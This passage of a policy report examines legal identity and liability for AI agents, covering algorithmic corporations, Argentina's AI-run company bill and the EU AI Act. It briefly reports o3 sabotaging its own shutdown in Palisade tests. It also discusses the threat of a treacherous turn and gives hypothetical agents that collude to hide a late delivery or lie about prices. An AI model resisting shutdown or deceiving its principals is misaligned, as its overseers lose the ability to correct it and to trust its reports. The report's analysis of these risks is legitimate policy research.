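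Prison can deter an employee, so the comparison between agents and employees works only if agents also respond to sanctions, as Arbel and colleagues believe they do. They support this with an online simulation in which readers can change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. The simulation shows that models can respond to a penalty described to them. It is weaker evidence about an agent in the middle of a long task, which may have no information about the penalty or may predict that it won't be caught.

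### Anna and Betty

Anna and Betty are identical twins, and whenever either does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. The law has to treat them as two people and find out which one did it.

In a second version of the story, each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what they both want. Anna confesses to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, and gives Betty her money so that a court can't take it from her. Punishing only the twin who committed the crime would also fail, because the other would still be free to pursue their shared goal. The law has to treat them as one and punish both.

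Arbel and colleagues conclude that a sanction must depend on how agents' goals are structured. Suppose two instances of the purchasing agent are negotiating with different sellers, and one lies about a competitor's price. If both instances serve the goal of lowering the manufacturer's costs, shutting down the liar achieves little because the other can continue with the same tactics. If each only aims to close its own deal, a penalty on both would punish one that had nothing to do with the lie. The instances could run on identical weights in both cases, so a court could not choose the right penalty by counting models.

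Some evidence suggests that this distinction already affects behaviour. Arbel and colleagues cite Palisade Research's tests, in which o3 sabotaged its own shutdown. Models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Such models may treat the loss of one copy as less serious if others survive.

### Why agents are hard to count

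A court that accepted this argument would still have to find out which pieces of software share a goal. Copies of an agent, like the seventeen in the story of the household network, may develop different goals because of their tasks. Agents built on different companies' models can work together closely enough to act as one. For example, the purchasing agent might hire a freight agent that runs on another model, and the two might agree to hide a late delivery from the manufacturer. They would share that goal, though no technical record would list them as a single agent.

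Some agents last for years and others for a few seconds. Agents can also be copied. If someone copies an agent with its instructions and full history, the two have equal claims to be the original. If one copy keeps the instructions and the other keeps the memory, it is unclear whether either is the original. Observing the agents may not help, because two agents with different goals can behave alike for a long time, and researchers can't reliably read an agent's goals from its weights.

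Gradual replacement is the oldest of these puzzles. In the story of the Ship of Theseus, sailors replace one plank at a time until none of the original wood is left, and philosophers ask whether it is still the same ship. The same question arises for the purchasing agent if, after the model swap on 2 September, the manufacturer rewrites the instructions in October and deletes the old lessons in November. Nothing from March would remain, yet no single change seems to have replaced one agent with another.

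Arbel and colleagues favour a psychological answer in the tradition of John Locke, in which beliefs and goals belong to the same agent if they work together to produce its actions, whatever hardware they run on. They apply the idea only to behaviour. They concede that psychological continuity doesn't settle how much an agent can change and still survive, and they try to make their proposal work without an answer.

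### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues want to give agents the permanence of a company, which survives even if its whole staff changes. Humans would own an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, but AIs would run it. The A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its owners would have to identify themselves when forming it, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded.

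An A-corp would act only through a digital certificate, whereas in an ordinary company people often have to work out whether an employee had authority to sign something. Suppose the manufacturer forms an A-corp for purchasing and puts $100,000 in its account. It gives the master key, a secret code that proves authority, to one instance of the purchasing agent, which can then issue limited tokens to other instances. One token might let a second instance read catalogues but not buy anything, and another might let a third spend up to $5,000 on freight before Friday.

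A seller who receives an order would check the token against a national registry, which would hold each A-corp's public keys and could also list the limits on each agent's authority. An order for $6,000 of freight would fail the check. If the check succeeded, the seller wouldn't need to know which instance placed the order or whether it was the same one as yesterday. Investigators could later trace a signature from the token to the master key, then to the A-corp and its owner.

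This resembles the delegation tokens that South and colleagues designed, but it has a different legal effect. The law would treat whatever the certificate authorised as the A-corp's own act, and the A-corp could not blame a rogue instance because the law would not recognise instances. The same rule would make a stolen key very dangerous, since whatever a thief authorised with it would apparently also count as the A-corp's act.

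The manufacturer would normally lose no more than it had put into the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use the new form, and partly because they see little benefit in punishing owners for harm they couldn't have prevented. Courts could make the owner pay if the A-corp had too little money for its business, or if the owner mixed the A-corp's money with their own or ordered the wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues are willing to make owners fully liable if experience shows that these exceptions are too narrow.

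Most of the technology already exists, but the law would have to change. Delaware, for instance, requires company directors to be natural persons. Arbel and colleagues cite as a precedent the laws of Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognise organisations governed by a "consensus algorithm". Those laws were written for blockchain groups, whose members often want to stay anonymous. Werbach also wants to build a register on a blockchain, but Arbel and colleagues consider this unnecessary and possibly harmful for a system meant to let the state find an agent's owner.

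### A mandate for agents and the businesses they deal with

Arbel and colleagues disagree with Werbach's view that a register can eventually work without a mandate. They expect many businesses to prefer dealing with A-corps, because a business could check what an A-corp owns and sue it. But a pedestrian hit by a self-driving vehicle had no chance to choose a registered one. Some agents will present false credentials, and money launderers will not want to see credentials at all. Even an honest shop may prefer not to ask for them, since checking costs money and might drive customers away.

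They therefore want duties on both sides of a transaction. An agent that takes economically significant actions would have to belong to a registered A-corp and present its credentials, and a business dealing with the agent would have to check them. A business that didn't might share liability for the harm, and unregistered agents might lose access to the financial system. A milder version would apply only in areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. Hadfield would also require businesses to turn away unregistered agents, but her register could record the human who answers for an agent without creating a company for it.

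The proposal is less clear about privacy. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a credit card, which lets a shop confirm that payment is valid while the bank withholds the customer's details unless a legal process requires them. But they also want A-corps to link AI actions publicly to known humans and to publish changes of ownership. If a shopper's A-corp buys medicine, the credential might hide the shopper's identity from the pharmacy's software, but anyone could still find it by looking up the A-corp's owner.

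### Whether A-corps would develop coherent goals

The registry and the certificate would provide thin identity. Arbel and colleagues make the bolder claim that A-corps would achieve thick identity by organising themselves into units with coherent goals, without anyone having to find out what those goals are.

The argument for the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, begins with the "resource constraint thesis". An agent needs resources to achieve almost any goal, and without computing power it can't run at all. If an A-corp holds those resources, the AI with the master key has a strong reason to protect them. It will give broad authority only to AIs that share its goals, because one that doesn't could spend the A-corp's money on something else. The law could then influence the whole group by threatening the A-corp's property.

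In one of their examples, one copy of Claude has instructions to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy holds the key. It might first let the Copenhagen copy compare prices for taxis to the airport, then let it book one, and grant it more authority only if it behaves well. The Copenhagen copy may accept because it can't do much without the A-corp's money.

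The keyholder will sometimes trust the wrong AI, and Arbel and colleagues rely on selection to deal with the results. An A-corp whose agents work against one another will waste its money, lose its computing power and close, while A-corps with coherent goals survive. The same process eliminates badly run human companies.

This argument depends on agents being unable to get what they need elsewhere. If the manufacturer pays the purchasing agent's computing bill directly, the agent will keep running after its A-corp goes bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered customers, whom they can sue, and a mandate would reinforce that preference. But an owner can always supply resources from outside, and many will find it convenient.

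The agent must also care about the future. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson argues that money could restrain an agent that has no human the law can reach only if the agent has a persistent identity, places a high value on money and faces a credible legal threat. The first condition is a problem for Arbel and colleagues, who expect the threat of losing property to turn a changing group of AIs into a lasting agent. Pearson thinks an agent has to last before the threat can work.

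Suppose the purchasing agent cheats a seller in August, the provider replaces its model on 2 September, and a court takes $40,000 from the A-corp in December. One advantage is that the court doesn't have to decide whether it is still the same agent. But the penalty would have deterred the August model only if that model's goals included the A-corp's fortunes after the model was replaced. An instance that exists for ten minutes to arrange one delivery may have no such goal.

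Arbel and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that AIs that care about their A-corp should produce more successful A-corps, and developers could train models inside A-corps to encourage such care. That might work, but the developer's training would then produce much of the effect that the argument attributes to legal incentives.

Keyholders would also need some idea of other AIs' goals. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that models have some access to their own internal states, but they accept that an instance of Claude may know little about the goals of a GPT model. Selection would have to correct keyholders' errors, and would do so only after an A-corp had failed. A failing A-corp can break contracts and injure people before it goes bankrupt. If its owner can form another for a small fee, the process starts again. Registration and capital costs would discourage this,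 but Arbel and colleagues don't set a minimum amount of capital.

Even successful selection would favour coherent A-corps, not necessarily law-abiding ones. Whether an A-corp obeys the law depends on what it can lose. Suppose one can make $30,000 by selling parts that it has reason to think are faulty, with a one in two chance of being caught and having to pay $100,000 in damages. An A-corp with $500,000 would end up with $480,000 on average if it cheated, so it does better by staying honest. One with $20,000 would have $50,000 after the sale and lose all of it half the time, leaving $25,000 on average, which is more than it started with. In this example, the penalty does not deter any A-corp with less than $30,000.

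Losing the chance to trade in future would add to the penalty, but only for an A-corp whose agents had long-term goals. Making the owner pay when the A-corp had too little capital would also help, although that would mean relying on human liability again. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), which includes other passages of Pearson's essay, warns of a shell corporation that is formally owned and traceable but leaves no real defendant able to pay. Registration would reveal who owned such a shell but would not add any capital to it.

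The money in an A-corp ultimately belongs to its human owners, who might take all of it out as dividends. An agent that expected this would have less reason to protect the money. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and suggest that owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets on the AIs' own goals, but few manufacturers would want to give their purchasing software money for this.

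The case for using A-corps to find an owner and pay some claims is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to create coherent agents. Arbel and colleagues base the second case on economic reasoning and a comparison with human firms. Researchers could test part of it by letting groups of agents run simulated A-corps for long periods, during which their models change and they face a realistic chance of being caught.

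### Feelings, hidden goals and AI wealth

Some readers will think the proposal treats software too much like a person. Arbel and colleagues reply that they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. Bacteria swim towards nutrients and away from toxins without, as far as anyone knows, wanting anything. This is a good answer to the worry about feelings, but it doesn't establish that an agent's behaviour is stable enough for a court to influence, given how much a new prompt can change it.

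A more serious objection concerns what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue a harmful goal. An A-corp could give such an AI money and legal rights while it waits. Arbel and colleagues argue that a dangerous AI would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if it does so where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that a legal way to gain wealth would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to help stop a rebel. These replies are strongest for an AI that has little to gain by breaking the law, and weaker for one whose assets might soon be beyond the courts' reach, because it could keep a perfect record until then.

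Even law-abiding A-corps might leave humans with a shrinking share of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that AI will probably generate great wealth with or without A-corps, and that without them much of it may go to a few companies. Governments could tax A-corps, share out the proceeds and ban AIs from critical sectors. These remedies all require humans to keep political control after losing much of their economic importance, which people worried about disempowerment doubt would happen.

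The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that companies run by algorithms should be banned because they would mainly be useful for crime and would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that large countries can control access to their markets and to computing power. Desai and Riedl (2026) object to imposing rules for humans on software at all. They argue that ordinary software engineering already addresses several of the concerns about agents, perhaps more effectively than the law disciplines human agents. In a client-server system, for example, a seller's server can refuse a request it doesn't permit, whatever the agent's goals are.

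### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has already proposed companies run by AI. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to make the country's companies law simpler and more flexible, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger told a Senate committee that the bill would create two new types of company, the trade publication Convergencialatina reported. Software or robots would manage an automated company, a form of corporation. AI would manage a decentralised autonomous organisation, which could hire humans for specific tasks. Sturzenegger said "we don't know" whether this would work.

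The bill differs from the A-corp proposal on ownership and liability. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) explains that an AI-run company could operate without shareholders, although a human would still be liable for its debts. An A-corp must have human owners, but they would normally risk only their investment.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. President Javier Milei's office replied on 18 June in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), arguing that AI-run companies would need a legal framework. It also noted that Harari had once praised limited liability companies as one of humanity's most ingenious inventions.

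In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues support the bill's general idea but not its details. An automated company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and its assets would be available to pay for harm caused by its agents. But the bill has no registry of agents, no digital keys and no requirement to disclose who ultimately benefits from the company. If an agent defrauds a shopper in Córdoba without naming its company, the shopper has a right to compensation but no way to find out whom to sue.

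They think these additions would answer Harari, because personhood would then give the state more control over agents that are entering the economy anyway. The additions would certainly help with tracing, but Harari's warning is also about power, and a properly registered company can still gain a great deal of it. On 11 August, Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the government's allies had revived the committee debate after the bill had stalled.

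### Duties without a corporation

Agents could have legal duties without owning anything. *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, proposes that developers design agents to obey the law, and that the law place duties on the agents themselves without making them full legal persons. The purchasing agent would then have a duty not to commit fraud, even if the manufacturer told it to.

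Legislators can also avoid giving agents duties by asking whether an act would have been illegal if a human had done it, as California's SB 53 does for theft and extortion. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* calls this the "Fictive Approach" and criticises it for encouraging courts to overlook important differences between humans and AI systems. For example, a human buyer who sent 10,000 misleading emails in an hour would almost certainly have planned it, but an agent might send them because of one bad line in a script.

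LawAI also raises a technical problem with applying employers' liability to agents. Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer pays for harm an employee causes at work only if the employee has committed a tort, a civil wrong such as negligence. If an agent has no duties, it is hard to see how it could commit a tort, so a court might have no wrong for which to hold the manufacturer liable. Giving the agent a duty would fill this gap even if the agent itself paid nothing.

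This avoids the weakest part of the A-corp argument, since an agent trained to obey the law doesn't need to fear losing property, but it depends heavily on that training. If the purchasing agent commits fraud anyway, a court can't collect damages from an agent that owns nothing, and the injured seller still needs thin identity to find the manufacturer.

### Checking each act before it happens

Werbach's bond and the A-corp's assets matter mostly after something has gone wrong. In a November 2026 paper, Blycha and colleagues propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which is meant to stop unauthorised acts before they happen. It would register an agent as a legal object rather than a person and tie it to the person or company responsible for it. Legal instruments readable by both people and software would set out what each registered agent may do.

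Suppose the manufacturer's instrument limits each order to $20,000 and a seller's instrument requires payment within 30 days. The purchasing agent tries to place an order for $25,000. Software on each side, which Blycha and colleagues call a legal interlock, checks the order against the instruments before it goes through. It can allow the order, refuse it or send it to a named person for a decision. The system would record each result. If the agent created a sub-agent, the register would list it under the original agent, and its authority could be no wider than the original's.

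The purchasing agent's goals matter much less here than in an A-corp, because a seller would refuse the $25,000 order even if it served the goals of the agent's other instances. But the interlock can enforce only the rules people have written down. A spending limit is easy to express, whereas a duty to negotiate honestly requires judging meaning and context, which software may get wrong. The system also works only if both sides use it, so it would not stop the agent from dealing with a seller that had never adopted it.

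Blycha and colleagues want the registry to be independent of every company that runs or deploys agents, so that governments don't have to trust what those companies say about their own products. But a private company, Nooriam, developed and maintains the system's two open protocols. A country could replace the registry software but would still depend on Nooriam, or a successor, for the specifications and for certifying that software follows them. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over as more organisations adopt the protocols.

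## The EU AI Act: regulating the system built around the model

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, already regulates more than the trained model. It has one set of rules for general-purpose AI models and another for AI systems, and an agent's tools, memory and instructions are part of the system. In principle, such a law could keep covering an agent as it changes, without a new register of agents. But the Act's main duties concerning changes to a system apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't begin until December 2027.

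### Models, systems and the parties responsible for them

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface.

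An agent has such components, so Hacker and Holweg (*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, 2026) classify it as a system with a model inside. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* similarly says that agents are not a separate category, because the existing definitions cover them. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

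Hacker and Holweg also count software that looks up documents for a model as part of the system, because it leaves the weights unchanged. The purchasing agent's 400 lessons and 60 scripts would belong to the system for the same reason. A rule for systems can therefore cover abilities in the weight-scope gap.

The Act uses "provider" for both the company that develops a model and the one that supplies a finished system. In this report's terms, the main duties are divided as follows.

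| Party | Any agent built on a general-purpose model | If the agent is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53); for the most capable models, also test for and reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Agree in writing what information and help the provider will get (Article 25(4)) |
| Provider | Make sure people who interact directly with the agent know it is an AI, and mark the content it generates (Article 50) | Manage risks, document the system, keep records, and design for human oversight, accuracy and robustness (Articles 9 to 15) |
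| Deployer | Label deepfakes and some published text (Article 50) | Monitor the agent and keep its logs (Article 26) |

The purchasing agent's provider would have to tell sellers who chat with the agent that they are talking to an AI. Hacker and Holweg think an email from the agent would need no such notice, because the seller wouldn't be interacting with the system directly. The manufacturer would have almost no duties, although it decides what the agent can do with its money.

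Some of the rules for models also take into account more than the weights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can also consider autonomy and tool use when deciding which models to designate as posing such risk. Developers who sign a voluntary code of practice agree to test these models with tools and scaffolding, though both Gardhouse et al. and Chan et al. note that such tests can't cover everything added later. A company that adds its own tools to a model doesn't normally take on the developer's duties. Under Commission guidelines, it usually does so only if it changes the weights using at least about a third as much computing power as the original training.

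### Why most agents are not high-risk

Under Article 6, an agent can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Or its intended purpose can be listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants falls under Annex III, but the purchasing agent doesn't, even after it gains the power to pay invoices, because buying bearings isn't a listed purpose.

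An agent's risk category depends on what it is for, not how much it can do. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets around the world. One bad update could disable a huge number of these devices, but the agent fits none of the high-risk categories.

An agent in a listed area may also avoid high-risk classification under Article 6(3). CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that drew on support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, explains that a provider can classify a system as not high-risk if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because the system only prepares material for someone else's assessment. An authority that disagrees can overrule the provider under Article 80.

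General-purpose agents are harder to classify because a company may sell one assistant for everything from booking travel to hiring. Hacker and Holweg argue that such an agent isn't high-risk unless its provider specifically intends a high-risk use. They point to Article 25(1)(c), under which a general-purpose system becomes high-risk when someone changes its purpose to a high-risk one. That rule would be pointless if all such systems were high-risk from the start.

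A month later, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) took a stricter view. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the guidelines treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't exclude a use that the provider's marketing promotes. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

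Under this reading, Article 25(1)(c) would still apply to a customer who ignored a genuine exclusion. But the reading gives providers a strong reason to write exclusions, because under Article 25(2) a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use doesn't have to help a customer who goes ahead anyway. A shop that used an agent with such an exclusion to screen job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system, possibly without any help from the company that built the agent.

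The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that postponed them, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The transparency rules in Article 50 began to apply in August 2026.

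Article 111(2) exempts systems from the high-risk duties if they reach the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore release a hiring agent before the cut-off, let it accumulate lessons for years, and argue that its design had never changed.

### What the Act requires when an agent changes

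The phrase "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" allows for change but doesn't require anyone to act on it. The purchasing agent was an AI system when its memory was empty and is still one now that it has saved 400 lessons. Because it isn't high-risk, nobody has to reassess it when it saves a lesson or gains a payment tool.

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in this assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then needs a new assessment under Article 43(4). The EU's general guide to product rules suggests that the provider wouldn't have to repeat tests on anything the change didn't affect.

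Under an exception in Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider predetermined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If that system were an agent with a memory, the rules might apply as follows.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
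|---|---|
| The agent saves lessons about which applicants managers chose | Probably not, if the provider described this learning and its limits in the first assessment |
| The retailer adds a tool that analyses applicants' videos | Probably, if the first assessment did not foresee it |
| The retailer also uses the agent to choose staff for promotion | Probably, because the purpose has changed |
| The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, even though the code and training data are the same |
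| The vendor swaps in a newer model that changes the accuracy of the rankings | Depends on whether the first assessment allowed for it |

CERRE discusses all of these changes except the saved lessons. The lessons should qualify for the exception if "learning" covers more than changes to the weights, but the Act doesn't settle this.

CERRE wants official guidance to recognise that new tools, scaffolding and instructions can all make a system riskier. But the provider has much control over the exception, because it decides how much future change to describe in the first assessment. For hiring systems, the provider normally carries out that assessment itself. CERRE reads the exception as limited to changes within the original risk assessment, so a broad statement that "the agent will learn from managers' decisions" shouldn't cover every later change.

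*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. On this view, a provider must not only describe an agent's memory in advance but also be able to track how that memory changes the agent's behaviour.

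If the retailer adds the video tool and this counts as a substantial modification, Article 25(1)(b) makes the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties. CERRE finds no direct duty for the retailer to tell the original vendor about the change. Responsibility is less clear if the agent wrote the video tool itself, the way the purchasing agent wrote its scripts, because Article 25 places responsibility on a party that makes a modification, and no person would have made this one.

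CERRE describes a similar problem with a system's purpose. A general assistant connected to a company's computer systems might start comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task, although nobody had deployed it for hiring. The assistant may never have had a conformity assessment, and without one there would be no baseline for deciding whether it had changed substantially.

CERRE suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. It otherwise wants routine updates to remain exempt, so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. CERRE's corporate members have an obvious interest in that exemption, although the periodic review would add to their costs. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission notice, lists planned guidance on substantial modification, which had not appeared when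 CERRE published its paper in June 2026.

Post-market monitoring may deal better with changes in an agent's memory. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, whether or not any single change is substantial. If the hiring agent began to reject more older applicants in July, the provider could notice the pattern without knowing which lesson had caused it. But the provider would need data from its customers, and each customer's agent might have learned something different.

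Registration takes less account of these differences. Under Articles 49 and 71, providers must enter most high-risk systems from Annex III in an EU database and keep the entries up to date. An entry describes a product, its purpose and briefly how it works, with no separate field for memory or tools. If a vendor supplied the same hiring agent to 300 retailers, one entry would cover all 300 copies, whatever each had learned. A retailer that became a provider by adding the video tool would need its own entry. An applicant could look up the product in the database, but would need a register like Hadfield's or Werbach's to identify the particular agent that had rejected them.

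### Gardhouse and colleagues' criticisms

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act applies to agents but is poorly suited to them. They criticise it as "artifact-centric", meaning that it bases duties on a model or system whose risks officials can supposedly assess at a fixed point in time. An agent's risks also depend on where it works and what tools and permissions it has.

In an experiment they describe, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business, and the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving staff steep discounts. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate assessment of the agent at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to its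 behaviour at the newspaper.

The criticism is strongest on classification, because an agent outside the high-risk category can gain dangerous powers without creating new duties for anyone. It is weaker on the rules for substantial modification, which can cover the addition of a new tool. Even for high-risk agents, some requirements are hard to apply. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance must balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, so there may be no single correct answer to measure it against.

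Gardhouse and colleagues also describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties each control part of an agent and none has a complete view of its risks. Suppose the hiring agent rejects a good applicant because a tool misread a date on a CV. The developer has never seen the tool, the provider may not know that the retailer connected it, and the retailer can't examine the model. The company that made the tool may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the Act. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make such suppliers share information. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling in one place the information the Act already generates, for example at the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules for models.

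Pooling information would help only if it were current. Much of the Act's reporting takes place before release, and companies can generally meet their later duties with periodic reports. Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to be able to continually see what agents do, but somebody would have to analyse the data.

The AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units, some of which do not deal with enforcement. Its senior technical jobs paid about $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 for technical jobs at METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had 30 people working on a much narrower set of risks. Giving the AI Office continuous data from agents would achieve little without more people to read it.

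### Hacker and Holweg's orchestration layer

Companies often combine several narrow agents instead of building one that does everything, because narrow agents are cheaper to build, test and reuse. Coordinating these agents is called orchestration, and it includes splitting a job into tasks, choosing an agent for each, maintaining a shared memory, and pausing for human approval. Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards orchestration, where interactions between agents create new risks.

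CERRE's example of a hospital with four AI systems shows how this can happen even without agents. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Two others, from different vendors, use that score to advise on anaesthetic and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor then retrains its system on more recent patients, under a plan it had declared in advance. The scores become more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system was designed for the old pattern of scores, so its alarms may become less reliable. Nobody has changed the ward system, and probably none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification.

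The Commission's draft guidelines partly address such combinations. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk under EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the guidelines treat several systems that together influence a decision as one system for high-risk classification. This would stop a company from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing a hiring agent into five smaller ones. But classification alone doesn't determine who must check the whole combination after one vendor updates its part.

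Hacker and Holweg propose relatively modest changes to the AI Act. They want deployers of autonomous high-risk agents to follow a set oversight schedule, with minimum review intervals and written records. They also want lawmakers to confirm that someone who uses a general-purpose agent for medical diagnosis becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though medical device law goes by the original manufacturer's intentions.

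Their remaining proposal for the Act would require developers of general-purpose models to share information with these new providers, who may otherwise be unable to show, for example, what data the model was trained on. The Omnibus made a related change in July. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the amended Article 25(2) specifies the documents, known failures and technical access that the original provider of a system must share. The article still exempts a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

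Hacker and Holweg also consider a new legal category for general-purpose AI agents, or "GPAI agents". It would cover widely used agents that other companies build into their own products, such as one that coordinates many others. Checking such an agent once would be cheaper than having every customer check it. The category could also include powerful agents built on models too small to trigger the existing model rules, which would narrow the weight-scope gap.

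They nevertheless see no urgent need for it. They think most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers, and that the EU's cybersecurity and liability laws address much of the rest. They accept that the case for a new category may get stronger as agents gain persistent memory and depend less on any one model.

Their first reason is hard to reconcile with their concern about orchestration. If a danger arises from how a company combines agents, tests on the model may not reveal it. Hacker and Holweg reply that Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to foresee and reduce this risk. But a developer can't know which agents each customer will connect, or what those agents will have saved in memory.

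The two papers agree that agents are systems, that their risks depend on where and how people use them, and that downstream companies need better information from developers. They disagree about how much of the Act can stay as it is. Hacker and Holweg consider its structure workable and would keep intended purpose as the test for high risk. Gardhouse and colleagues see that test as much of the problem. They also want public authorities to monitor agents more closely, whereas Hacker and Holweg's review schedule would leave most of the monitoring to the deployer.

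Gardhouse and colleagues suggest using laws that already govern the areas where agents work, such as contract, tort and financial law, but leave the details to later research. Hacker and Holweg propose a contract-law system in which each agent would carry a standard grade of authority, shown to people as a traffic-light colour and readable by other software as data. An agent's deals would bind the company that deployed it unless the other side knew, or should have known, that the agent had exceeded its authority. The law would also prohibit agents from making certain kinds of deal, or require extra safeguards, perhaps for commitments above €1 million.

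These contract rules would cover the purchasing agent, which the high-risk rules leave out. A seller could rely on the agent's grade of authority without knowing which model it ran on or what it had learned since March. The manufacturer would have to pay for a foolish order within that authority, so it would have a reason to check the agent before raising its grade.

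## What happens to a registration when memory, tools or the model change

A seller who relies on an agent's grade of authority doesn't need to know what the agent has learned, but a regulator who registers or licenses the agent may. If the lessons and scripts an agent saves make little difference to what it can do, its registry entry will still be roughly right six months after filing. Otherwise, somebody has to keep correcting the entry. Since September 2025, several research groups have measured how much agents change while their weights stay the same.

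### How much agents gain from memory and skills

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents 97 tasks at a simulated bank. In each task the agent talked to a customer, played by another model, and had to find the right rules among about 700 policy documents before acting. The agent attempted every task four times. A control version could search the documents but kept nothing between attempts. Another started with an empty memory. After each failure, it received the correct sequence of actions and used it to write a rule for later use.

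On the first attempt, Mistral Large solved 6 tasks without memory (the control) and 9 with a memory that was still empty, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth attempt, the version with memory solved 23, while the control had not improved. Averaged over the four attempts, Mistral succeeded 17.0% of the time with memory and 6.4% without. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, succeeded 39.7% of the time with memory and 24.8% without. Mistral's success rate also rose, from 6.4% to 10.3%, when it learned only whether it had succeeded.

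The agents met the same tasks repeatedly, so the experiment doesn't measure how well their rules would help with new kinds of work. But a purchasing agent does much the same jobs every week, so repeated tasks are a fair imitation of its work. The feedback the agents received was always correct, whereas a manager who corrects a purchasing agent will sometimes be wrong. Tablan and colleagues ran each version only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested.

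Skills prepared by people can help by a similar amount. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, from scientific analysis to office work. Expert-prepared skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Li and colleagues tested skills that agents wrote for themselves on three of the combinations, and each scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Some agents never found the skills they had written. Others put effort into writing skills that they could have put into the task, or followed skills that were wrong but written confidently. In finance, *FinSkillBench* (2026) found that agents loaded their own skills in nearly 98% of runs, excluding one model, but that the skills rarely made them more accurate. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026)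 found, using a collection of 34,000 skills, that even good skills help less when an agent has to choose them itself.

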